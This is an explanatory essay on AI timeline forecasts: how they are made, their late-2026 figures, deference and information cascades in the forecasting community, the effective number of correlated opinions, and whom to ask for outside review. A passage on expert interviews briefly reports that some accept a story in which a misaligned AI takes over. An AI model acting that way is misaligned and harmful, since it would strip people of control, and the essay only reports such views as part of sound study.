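# Gathering and weighing outside feedback on long-range AI forecasts

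## Timeline forecasts and the people who make them

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. A full forecast is a probability distribution over years, but people more often quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders plan around these forecasts without past cases to guide them, because the event has never occurred.

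In a typical forecast from 2021, Holden Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100, which leaves about one chance in three that it does not come this century. Quoting only the median, 2060, would leave out most of this, including the 10% that matters to someone who needs a plan ready by 2036.

Transformative AI usually means AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky's wording, "a new, qualitatively different future", is looser, and other writers define the term in other ways, so a forecast means little without the definition it uses.

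### Why the target matters

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 2042, compared with 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The dates are 56 years apart even though occupations consist of tasks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, reports that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though it thinks differences in definition and wording may contribute.

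Other forecasters choose narrower targets. The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, works with a ladder of them:

- An **automated coder** exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
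- A **top-expert-dominating AI** (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has no agreed place on this ladder, and each group that forecasts it uses its own threshold. Some people have a different kind of event in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several, including the first large effects in the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Either could come well after the laboratory milestone that makes it possible.

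### Three ways of making a forecast

One way is to extrapolate a trend, alone or inside a larger model. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple version that a reader can work through by hand. It starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that this excess keeps doubling at a constant rate:

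months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put today's uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026 to May 2028.

The inputs to this calculation are harder to settle than the arithmetic. Surveys of Anthropic's own staff, after an allowance for one unusually strong model, suggested that uplift doubles about every three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo used five months because he partly deferred to two other researchers, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought uplift doubles more slowly. Forecasters distinguish an independent impression, which is what a person would believe from their own reasoning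 alone, from an all-things-considered view, which also takes other people's views into account. Deference means adopting a view because someone else holds it, without having checked the reasons. Here, partly deferring on the doubling time moved the forecast date about six months later.

The second method, a survey, asks many people the same question and reports the middle and the spread of their answers. The largest continuing survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year series of forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years.

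Personal judgement usually decides the final forecast, even when there is a model. Brendan Halstead, also of the AI Futures Project, had a model that gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for "unknown unknowns". Karnofsky used his judgement to weigh several methods. An expert survey and a model of the computing power needed to match a human brain both reached a 50% chance between 2055 and 2060. A third estimate, based only on how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much they had invested, gave 13% by 2060. Karnofsky's own figure was 50%, in line with the first two.

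### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The figures below come from three sources with quite different methods. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) appeared in April, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replaced its forecast dates with much earlier ones on 10 November. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives its panel's answers from April and May. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who chooses to enter one, and the dates here are from its list of AGI questions as it appeared in July 2026.

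| Source | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody substantially slows progress on purpose | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
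| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Some of the spread comes from forecasting different things. An automated coder needs to master one profession, while the institute's AGI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's dates are also conditional, which people tend to leave out when quoting them. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date only if that happens. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under this condition gives about 40%, though medians from a panel do not combine exactly. The unconditional median would therefore fall after 2050.

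Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, since the institute's AGI and TED-AI are fairly similar targets but their forecasts are two decades apart. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the panel answered before the evidence that moved the AI Futures authors was available. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, the AI Futures authors inferred a speed-up of a size to which even their most aggressive model-based distribution had given a probability of less than 4%. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

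The forecasters behind that shift say they published in haste and would love to be corrected. Zvi, who follows the same evidence closely and also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. This makes the reasoning harder to check, because a critic would look there first for reasons to expect a slowdown.

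### Insiders and outsiders

Much of this work comes from three overlapping communities. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Rationalism grew up online around the study of clear reasoning and its failures. Alignment research is the technical effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Their members read the same forums, share some funders and often know one another. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, when he published his forecast, and he disclosed that his organisation had produced many of the technical reports behind it. He also set out a sceptic's complaint that the whole discussion was "small, homogeneous and insular", and agreed with it. But he rejected the conclusion that one should do nothing until a mature field of experts exists, since the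 AI he was forecasting might arrive first.

An insider is someone who works or socialises in effective altruist, rationalist or alignment research circles. An outsider is someone with relevant knowledge or forecasting skill who does not belong to those circles. The line is blurred. An engineer at an AI laboratory may never have attended an effective altruism meeting but still share most of the assumptions and interests of colleagues who have. A university economist may take a grant from a safety funder and remain unconvinced of its views. LEAP includes people from both groups, such as Benjamin Todd, a panellist who co-founded the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and Arvind Narayanan, an adviser who is a computer scientist and public critic of predictions of AI catastrophe.

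Outsiders fall into several groups. Some are domain experts, who work on a subject the forecast depends on, such as neuroscience, chip manufacturing or economic growth. Superforecasters may know little about these subjects and still be good at turning scattered evidence into a probability. Others doubt that certain probabilities deserve attention at all. Narayanan and his co-author approve of quantitative forecasts in general, but argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI rest on no validated method. Experts also disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between LEAP experts made up about half of all the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. A summary of "what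 outsiders think" will therefore depend on which outsiders were asked.

### What an outsider can supply

Outside reviewers respond to a forecast with a different probability, an objection to an argument, or a correction of fact. A forecaster who wants one of these but asks for another will probably waste the reviewers' time and their own.

A rival probability is someone else's number for the same event. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped to write the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors did. To get a useful number, the forecaster must define the event and the date exactly, and should ask before revealing their own figure, which would otherwise pull the answer towards it. The number can then go into an average, but it doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters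 predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and still hold very different timelines, because one of them thinks that benchmarks reveal less about progress towards human-level AI. For these two people, whether test scores carry over to real work is a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on the larger matter.

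Some critics object to a specific step in a forecast's reasoning. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam criticizes METR's "time horizon", which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human. He argues that tasks a machine can grade are tidier than real work. He reports that, in internal OpenAI data, the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. To get this kind of criticism, a forecaster has to show each step of the argument and ask which is weakest.

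How much the objection weakens the forecast depends on how much the forecast relies on that step. In April the AI Futures authors called the time horizon their best single piece of evidence, so Naam's point would have seriously weakened their forecast then. By August they were also extrapolating from coding uplift and company revenue, and got similar dates from all three. The November forecast relies most on METR's study of Anthropic, whose data Naam hardly uses because the company has released less detail. So he may well be right about the charts without having refuted the newest forecast, although the suspicion that measured gains shrink in messy conditions still applies to it.

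Factual corrections are the easiest feedback to act on. After the first LEAP results came out, critics found that the Forecasting Research Institute had misdescribed answers to a question framed as a prediction of other people's later judgement, and the institute revised its report. It did not need to trust the critics' views on AI, because anyone could compare the report with the question. Forecasters attract such corrections by publishing their data, code and exact wording. A correction may change the final number a little or a lot, and forecasters find out by rerunning the calculation. When Lifland updated the model in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) in response to feedback, his timelines lengthened "noticeably but not greatly".

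### The order of the work

A forecaster who wants to use outside criticism should first assess the agreement they already have. Ten colleagues who learned the subject from the same few reports may be worth only two or three fully independent opinions. Without some idea of this effective number of opinions, the forecaster can't judge how much a dissenting opinion should count against the group's.

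The next step is choosing whom to ask, which depends on where the forecast is weakest and which kind of feedback would help there. The step after that is elicitation, the general term for using a set procedure to get probabilities from people. Where two sides have argued for years without changing their views, an adversarial collaboration may be more useful. This is a joint project in which people who disagree agree on what evidence would decide between them.

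Forecasters should check the track records of the people giving feedback before changing a forecast, since reputation is a poor guide. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the past eighteen months of AI progress by more than AI experts had. After checking, the forecaster should correct errors, rework any arguments weakened by objections, and pool what remains, using a rule to combine several people's probabilities into one. It helps to write down their own independent estimate before pooling. Otherwise, the next person who consults them will receive a blend of views as if it were a new opinion, and may count some of those views twice.

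## How much agreement inside the community proves

Suppose a hundred people who follow AI closely all expect transformative AI before 2040. If each of them reached that view alone and from different evidence, their agreement would be a very strong reason to believe it. If ninety-nine of them got it from the hundredth, their agreement should count as one opinion. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* illustrates the mistake of counting repeated opinions as separate evidence with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a reader goes through identical copies of a newspaper and grows surer of the headline with each one. Insiders' views on AI timelines fall somewhere between these two cases, and their agreement is stronger evidence the more independently they reached it.

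### Who listens to whom

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of the people who quoted a timeline had worked one out for themselves. Everyone might then be treating everyone else's date as independent, when all the dates came from the same ten or so people. Clarke expected this to make people overconfident, and to lead small groups to drift towards the same date because their members mostly talk to each other.

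A reader of the post, Evan Gaensbauer, replied with a case from 2018. More than a dozen people had told Gaensbauer that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When Gaensbauer asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so, and the belief traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. Deferring to him had led these people to the right conclusion, but anyone who counted their opinions as independent would have badly overestimated the evidence.

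People often do not notice that they are deferring. Another reader pointed out that someone who hears a date together with a technical reason may think the reason convinced them, when they could not have judged it and are simply trusting the speaker. They also hear mostly one side, because speakers seldom volunteer the counterarguments.

In the same month, Clarke ran a survey to find out whom people deferred to. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the answers of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, the main rationalist forum, who named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as frequent as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence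 Research Institute (MIRI), came next, well ahead of everyone else. Giving extra points for first choices changed the order slightly but barely affected the overall picture.

Clarke also grouped people whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. One cluster contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and "bio anchors", Cotra's report on how much computing power it would take to match a human brain. Karnofsky's 2021 forecast drew on that report, so averaging his date with Cotra's would have counted much of the same work twice.

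Ninety-one volunteers may not represent the users of these forums, let alone everyone who acts on a timeline. The survey did not record how much weight respondents gave to each person they deferred to. Respondents also did not share a definition of deferring. One might read a report for half an hour and call the result an independent impression, while another would call it deference. A commenter suggested that the results show whom people claim to defer to, because having a view of one's own carries some prestige. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular people on the list themselves deferred to the more popular ones. If so, the survey understates how concentrated opinion was.

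The survey also reflects the period just before ChatGPT's release, and the list of names would surely be different today. But forecasters still defer to one another. Kokotajlo was among the people others deferred to in 2022, and in August 2026 he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast coding uplift doubles. Anyone who adopts his date of May 2028 is therefore adopting a blend of three people's opinions. He disclosed this deference openly, as Clarke had asked forecasters to do.

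### A consensus from two clues

Copying can mislead a group even when every member reasons perfectly. One way this happens is through an information cascade, which begins when earlier people's actions give someone good reason to ignore their own evidence. Economists have studied cascades since the early 1990s, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the results.

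Their simplest model applies equally well to forecasters. In this version, AI will arrive either early or late, with equal probability, and each forecaster has a private clue that is right 60% of the time. They announce "early" or "late" one after another, and each hears the earlier announcements but never learns the clues behind them.

1. Ann's clue points to early, so she says "early".
2. Bob can tell from this what Ann's clue was. If his own clue also points to early, he says "early". If it points to late, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose that, one way or the other, he says "early".
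3. Carol's clue points to late. She knows that Ann's clue pointed to early and that Bob's probably did. Putting all this together, she finds a 53% chance of early, so she says "early" despite her clue.
4. Dan realises that Carol would have said "early" whatever her clue was. Her announcement tells him nothing, which leaves him in the position she was in. He says "early", and so does everyone after him.

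The announcements justify only a 63% chance that the answer is "early", however long the queue grows. That is barely more than Ann's clue alone justified. An observer who mistook the first ten announcements for ten separate clues would put the chance at 98%. If the forecasters had shown each other their clues, a long queue would almost certainly have settled on the right answer.

The same clues in a different order can produce a unanimous "late". Reputation makes the problem worse, because if everyone knows that Ann's clue is slightly more reliable than theirs, Bob follows her without tossing a coin, and the consensus then rests on a single clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits this effect. Discussion of AI timelines tends to go in the opposite order, since the most respected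 forecasters write the reports that newcomers read first.

The model does not fit timeline forecasting exactly, because it depends on people making coarse choices, such as "early" or "late". When people can give any number they like, each person's clue usually shifts their answer a little, so later people can infer something about the clue. Timeline forecasters do give numbers, and many publish their reasons at length, which is close to showing their clues. But much of what insiders observe about each other is coarse, such as who has "short timelines", who left a doctorate for a job in AI safety, and which project got a grant. Even a precise number is informative only if the listener knows how much of it the speaker took from other people.

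Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little evidence. A small piece of public news can overturn one, so a community in a cascade can be expected to change its mind suddenly and together. This is hard to use as a test for cascades, because important news can also change many people's minds at once.

Experiments suggest that the danger is real outside the model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a 2026 paper on combining estimates from AI systems, cites 2011 work by Lorenz and colleagues, who found that social influence brings people's estimates closer together without making them more accurate. It adds that, according to later work, the effect depends on who can influence whom.

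### Who joins and who pays

Agreement can prove little even when people formed their opinions separately. Nguyen imagines someone who thinks the Paleo diet is best and gathers a circle of trusted peers because they think so too. Each of them may have reached this view alone, but their agreement is weak evidence for it because they were chosen for holding it.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks something similar has happened with AI risk. His *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* reproduces a discussion among members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety. Somebody who hears the case for AI catastrophe and finds it absurd is unlikely to stay in the field for years to argue against it, and will do something else instead. Members mention neuroscientists who doubt that bigger networks will be enough and engineers who find progress more plodding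 than extraordinary. These skeptics don't develop their objections beyond a first reaction, while believers spend whole careers improving their arguments. A fair-minded newcomer who compares the two will find the believers better prepared, whether or not they are right.

Philosophy of religion offers a parallel. A commenter on Clarke's 2022 post cited a survey of philosophers in which 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. These specialists know the arguments best, but belief is one of the reasons people choose the field. Sempere's colleagues admitted that selection does not make a view false. Defenders of evolution were right, for example, even though they also compiled answers to every creationist objection.

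Sempere has also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area tend to become more worried about AI. He attributes this largely to social pressure. Another possible explanation is that they meet people who work at AI companies and learn things outsiders don't know. The observation fits both explanations, and both may well be true of the same person.

Money and friendship also tie the community together. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. METR, whose measurements underlie much of the AI Futures Project's forecast, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and has hired people from Coefficient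 Giving and 80,000 Hours. Many of the researchers in the Bay Area share offices, houses and social lives.

None of this requires dishonesty, and Transformer's sources generally thought people handled conflicts of interest in good faith. The worry is a bubble in which "groupthink may be mistaken for truth". A funder who finds short timelines plausible will naturally think better of applicants who take them seriously, and applicants have little reason to volunteer doubts. Insularity also has benefits. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in this field. Researchers can get detailed criticism much sooner on LessWrong, although mostly from people who share their premises.

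### Bubble or echo chamber

Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of closed community. In an epistemic bubble, members do not hear some relevant voices, often by accident, as when people get their news from friends who resemble them. In an echo chamber, members hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Showing people in a bubble the missing evidence can be enough to burst it. In an echo chamber this may backfire, because members expected outsiders to disagree and already have an explanation for it. For example, an insider who has learned that sceptics cannot grasp exponential growth will take each new sceptic as further evidence of that.

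The timelines community looks more like a bubble than an echo chamber, though it shows traces of both. Open Philanthropy paid attention to outsiders early on and commissioned reviews of its reports from economists and machine learning researchers. Lifland changed his model after criticism. But the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Clarke's 2022 post, described a habit of "anti-deference". For example, when Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic, argues that deep learning cannot lead to AGI, insiders who do not take him seriously may react by expecting AGI even sooner. Miller also thought that insiders ignored whole relevant fields, from evolutionary psychology to the history of technology.

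Many of these complaints come from insiders. Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, between March 2023 and February 2024 (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024). Eight of them called the community too insular, and four thought its members did not think enough for themselves. One interviewee, Holly Elmore, suspected that rationalists had kept to themselves on purpose so that they could work only with people who shared their views. A true echo chamber would be unlikely to produce so many internal critics.

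McLean also found more disagreement than he expected, and concluded that the field is more divided on many important questions than an outsider might infer. He had asked people to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. Seven respondents thought that the first human-level AI would be broadly similar to the large language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Four thought that progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely.

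These counts are rough because not every topic came up in every interview and nobody from MIRI was available. Everyone McLean approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so their agreement on that point is no better evidence than the Paleo circle's. Their disagreements are more informative and can be read in two ways. If people expect powerful AI soon for quite different reasons, a flaw in one argument doesn't affect the others, and the shared conclusion is more secure than if it depended on a single argument. Alternatively, people may have accepted the conclusion first and found their own arguments for it later. Asking each person when they first adopted the conclusion, and what would make them drop it, would help show which reading is right.

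### How many opinions a group is worth

A short calculation can quantify these worries. Suppose that each of n people makes a forecast, and that each person's error (the gap between their forecast and the truth) has mean zero and variance σ². The variance measures how far off a forecast typically is. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error.

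The sum of the errors contains n individual variances of σ² each. It also contains n(n − 1) covariances, one for every ordered pair of people, and each of these equals rσ². So

variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²

Averaging means dividing the sum by n, which divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = (σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

If the errors were independent, the average of m people's forecasts would have variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of opinions:

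effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

Clemen and Winkler (1985) took this approach in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described the upper limits it produces as "remarkably low". As n grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation r | 10 people | 100 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
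| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between insiders' errors is r = 0.6, a hundred insiders are worth about 1.7 independent opinions, and the variance of their average is 0.604 of one person's. Doubling the group to two hundred lowers this only to 0.602. Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is personal. Averaging cancels nearly all of the personal part, which accounts for 40% of the variance, but leaves the shared 60%. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes this remainder as a constant effect of correlation that adding experts does not reduce.

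Adding one outsider can improve a group's forecast far more than adding a second hundred insiders. If the outsider is as accurate as a single insider and makes unrelated mistakes, the best weighted average of the group and the outsider is worth about 2.7 independent opinions. A split within the community also helps. If the hundred insiders formed two camps of fifty with unrelated errors, they would be worth 3.3 independent opinions. McLean's finding therefore matters for this calculation as well as for the community's reputation.

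The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure r for timeline forecasters without knowing their errors, and so when transformative AI arrives. Questions that resolve sooner can give some indication. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds the same pattern among professional economic forecasters, whose errors can be checked. Averaging more of them improves accuracy, but the gains shrink sharply, partly because their errors depend on each other. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, similarly conclude that another correlated expert usually adds very little.

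How closely insiders agree can't be used to estimate r, because the shared part of their error moves everyone's date by the same amount and doesn't affect the spread of their forecasts. Suppose that individual errors have a standard deviation of ten years and r is 0.6. The forecasts would then have a standard deviation of about 6.3 years. An observer who treated a hundred of them as independent would conclude that their average was probably within about eight months of the truth, but its actual standard error would be 7.8 years.

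The formula also assumes that the group's common error is as likely to make forecasts too early as too late. Selection into the field could easily break this assumption, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to join a field that prepares for it. If everyone's forecast in the example were also biased five years too early, the typical error of the average would rise from 7.8 to 9.2 years. Recruiting more people in the same way would not remove this bias, even if they thought independently.

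### What insiders can answer

Insiders can reasonably reply that people who study a question properly often agree because they have found the answer. Nguyen accepts that even agreement through deference can be some evidence. In Nguyen's example, all scientists agree that climate change is coming. Most of them have not analysed the data and trust the climate specialists, but they have good grounds for choosing those specialists, so their agreement still carries some weight. Insiders could say the same of their trust in Cotra or Kokotajlo, whose reasoning they can read and whose assumptions they can change. But the comparison holds only for insiders who have read the reasoning and tried changing the assumptions, not for those who heard a date in casual conversation.

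This reply is compatible with the calculation, which compares the group with one of its own members and doesn't measure how accurate that member is. Suppose an outsider's typical error is twice as large as an insider's, which makes the variance four times as large. Matching the average of the hundred insiders would then take about seven such outsiders whose mistakes are unrelated. So a group can be very repetitive and still be the best source available. Outsiders also share errors with one another, since economists read the same economics and superforecasters learn similar rules of thumb.

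Insiders can also point out that they took short timelines seriously when most experts did not. That is evidence about how accurate they are rather than how many of them agree, and it needs checking against the forecasts they got wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether it can ever be good to stay in a bubble. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues that people in one should always try to get out. The question is less absolute for a forecaster, because a small group that shares vocabulary and assumptions can build a detailed model quickly. Most of the harm comes later, if its members treat their agreement about the model as a test of it.

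### Acting without a consensus

Insiders' agreement is weak evidence, but Karnofsky argued in 2021 against waiting for a wider body of experts to agree. He accepted that no such consensus existed. He thought no existing field could produce one, because forecasting transformative AI draws on neuroscience, economics, history and the study of probability, and no job or qualification covers them all.

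Karnofsky imagines a sceptic who finds the whole idea too wild, notes how much it resembles self-delusion, and does not feel able to judge the arguments. The sceptic asks him to come back when there is a mature field of hundreds or thousands of experts who have criticised each other's work and reached the kind of consensus that exists on climate change. Karnofsky had felt most of this himself at times, and objected only to waiting for such a field to develop.

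His most practical objection was that there might not be time. He compared the situation to a world in which greenhouse gas emissions had only just begun to rise and climate science did not yet exist. Waiting decades for the science before cutting emissions would be a bad idea. This argument isn't circular, because it needs only a modest chance that AI comes soon, such as his 10% by 2036. But it is a reason to prepare, not evidence that the forecast is right. Also, the shorter a group's timelines become, the less patience it may have for checking them. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that somebody who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel that there is no time to stand around writing papers.

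Karnofsky also thought that publishing was the best way to find a fatal flaw. He and his colleagues had first tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but could not state their case precisely enough for anyone to refute it. They then wrote detailed reports, had outside experts review most of them, and published. The reviewers disagreed with some important points, but Karnofsky judged that none of their disagreements showed the reports contradicting a clear expert consensus. He believed the hypothesis more strongly afterwards.

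He was probably right to publish, but the extra confidence is harder to justify. As he recognised, the people with the best counterarguments might find the subject too silly to bother with, and Sempere's point about selection gives a good reason to expect this. The lack of strong rebuttals in 2021 was therefore weak evidence. Events since have supported his claim that more attention would bring more scrutiny. Critics such as Naam now criticise individual charts in detail, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel that includes prominent doubters. Attention has also brought in new believers, many of whom will have deferred to other people's judgment.

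Karnofsky's last argument was that if people ignored every idea that lacked expert consensus, no idea could ever move from the fringe to acceptance, including the true ones. He had met a milder form of the problem at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that demands very strong evidence from the charities it recommends, and accepted that this standard could exclude some of the best opportunities. He would rather run some risk of self-delusion than miss something of enormous importance. His argument works against a sceptic who rejects everything without a consensus, but it doesn't show that any particular fringe idea deserves belief, because most false ideas also lack a consensus and their supporters could make the same argument. Karnofsky's own condition was that one should first investigate as far as is practical and fail to find a flaw, but how much that failure means depends on who investigated.

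A consensus would not answer the objection of Narayanan and his co-author, Sayash Kapoor, that estimates of extinction risk rest on no validated method. If they are right, a thousand experts who agreed on a figure would only be sharing the same untested method, and their number would add little support. Their argument is weaker against timeline forecasts, which include some steps that people can check within months, such as whether coding uplift keeps doubling on schedule. But even if those steps happened as predicted, the final step, from better software engineering to a transformed world, would remain largely untested.

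A government that sets all such estimates aside must still choose what to do, and doing nothing also carries risk. Often the choice does not require a precise figure. Suppose a precaution costs one unit and would prevent a loss of 100 if transformative AI arrived within ten years. It is worth taking if the chance of arrival is above 1%, so it hardly matters whether the true figure is 3% or 30%. Funding research or asking AI companies to report what their systems can do may be precautions of this kind, and for these Karnofsky has the stronger argument. If the precaution costs 20 units instead, it is worth taking only if the chance is above 20%, so the decision depends on the disputed number. The government would also be imposing the cost on people who never accepted the forecast, whereas Karnofsky was advising a funder on its own grants. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a tested method is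 much more reasonable for a measure like this, and another hundred insiders who agreed on 30% would do very little to meet it.

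## Deciding whom to ask

Because a forecast of transformative AI draws on several fields, splitting it into smaller questions shows where each kind of expert can help. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy estimated a chance of at least 10% that by 2100 AI will make the world economy grow by 30% a year, about ten times its current rate. That figure is roughly the chance that human-level AI arrives early enough (above 30%) multiplied by the chance that such growth follows if it does (above one in three). An AI researcher can help assess the first probability and a growth economist the second, but neither is an authority on the combined estimate.

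### Matching questions to knowledge

Karnofsky listed the questions behind his 2021 forecast and the fields each one draws on. The table shows some of these questions alongside the people who reviewed Open Philanthropy's report on each one.

| Question | Fields | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| How do AI models compare with animal and human brains? | AI, neuroscience | Neuroscientists |
| What would it cost to train a large AI system for a difficult task? | AI, curve-fitting | Machine learning researchers |
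| What would one predict from only the years, researchers and money spent so far? | Philosophy, probability | Academics who study uncertainty and probability |
| How likely is explosive economic growth this century? | Growth economics, economic history | Economists |
| What has AI hype been like in the past? | History | None |

The empty place in the last row matters because one of the most common objections to AI forecasts is that people have made such promises before.

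A forecaster should also work out which question affects the answer most. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), Davidson imagined someone who knew little more than how long people had been trying, and failing, to build human-level AI. This person starts with the chance of success they would have given the first year of research, 1956. Call it 1 in N. In the simplest version of the model, each failure lowers the chance for the next year, so that after n failed years it is 1 in (N + n). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years as well is

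(N + 63)/(N + 64) × (N + 64)/(N + 65) × … × (N + 78)/(N + 79)

Almost everything cancels, which leaves (N + 63)/(N + 79), and so

chance of success by 2036 = 16 ÷ (N + 79)

Davidson preferred values of N between 100 and 1,000, which give answers from 8.9% down to 1.5%. That is a sixfold difference, whereas he expected a different mathematical framework to change the result by less than a factor of two. Experts in probability could check the framework, but the choice of N mattered most, and it rests on comparisons with earlier ambitious technologies. A historian of technology would have been better placed to criticise that choice. Davidson wrote that this part needed much more empirical work.

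Splitting a forecast into steps can also distort it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accuses Open Philanthropy's Joe Carlsmith of a "Multiple Stage Fallacy" in a report that put the risk of AI ruin at about 5%. The fallacy is to multiply the probabilities of many steps while forgetting that success at the early steps makes the later ones more likely, or that the event could happen by another route. Each reviewer should therefore judge their step as if the earlier ones had happened, and say whether the event could happen without it.

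### What each group knows

Machine learning researchers know where current systems fail and which methods keep improving with more computing power. But building a technology is different from predicting its progress, so this knowledge doesn't make them good at predicting when advances will happen. Karnofsky compared relying only on AI researchers to relying on solar energy developers, or oil companies, to forecast climate change. His argument is weaker when the forecast is about automating AI research itself. Researchers at AI companies do that work every day, can see how much of it their tools now do, and may have used unreleased systems. They may also own shares in the company, which could bias their forecasts.

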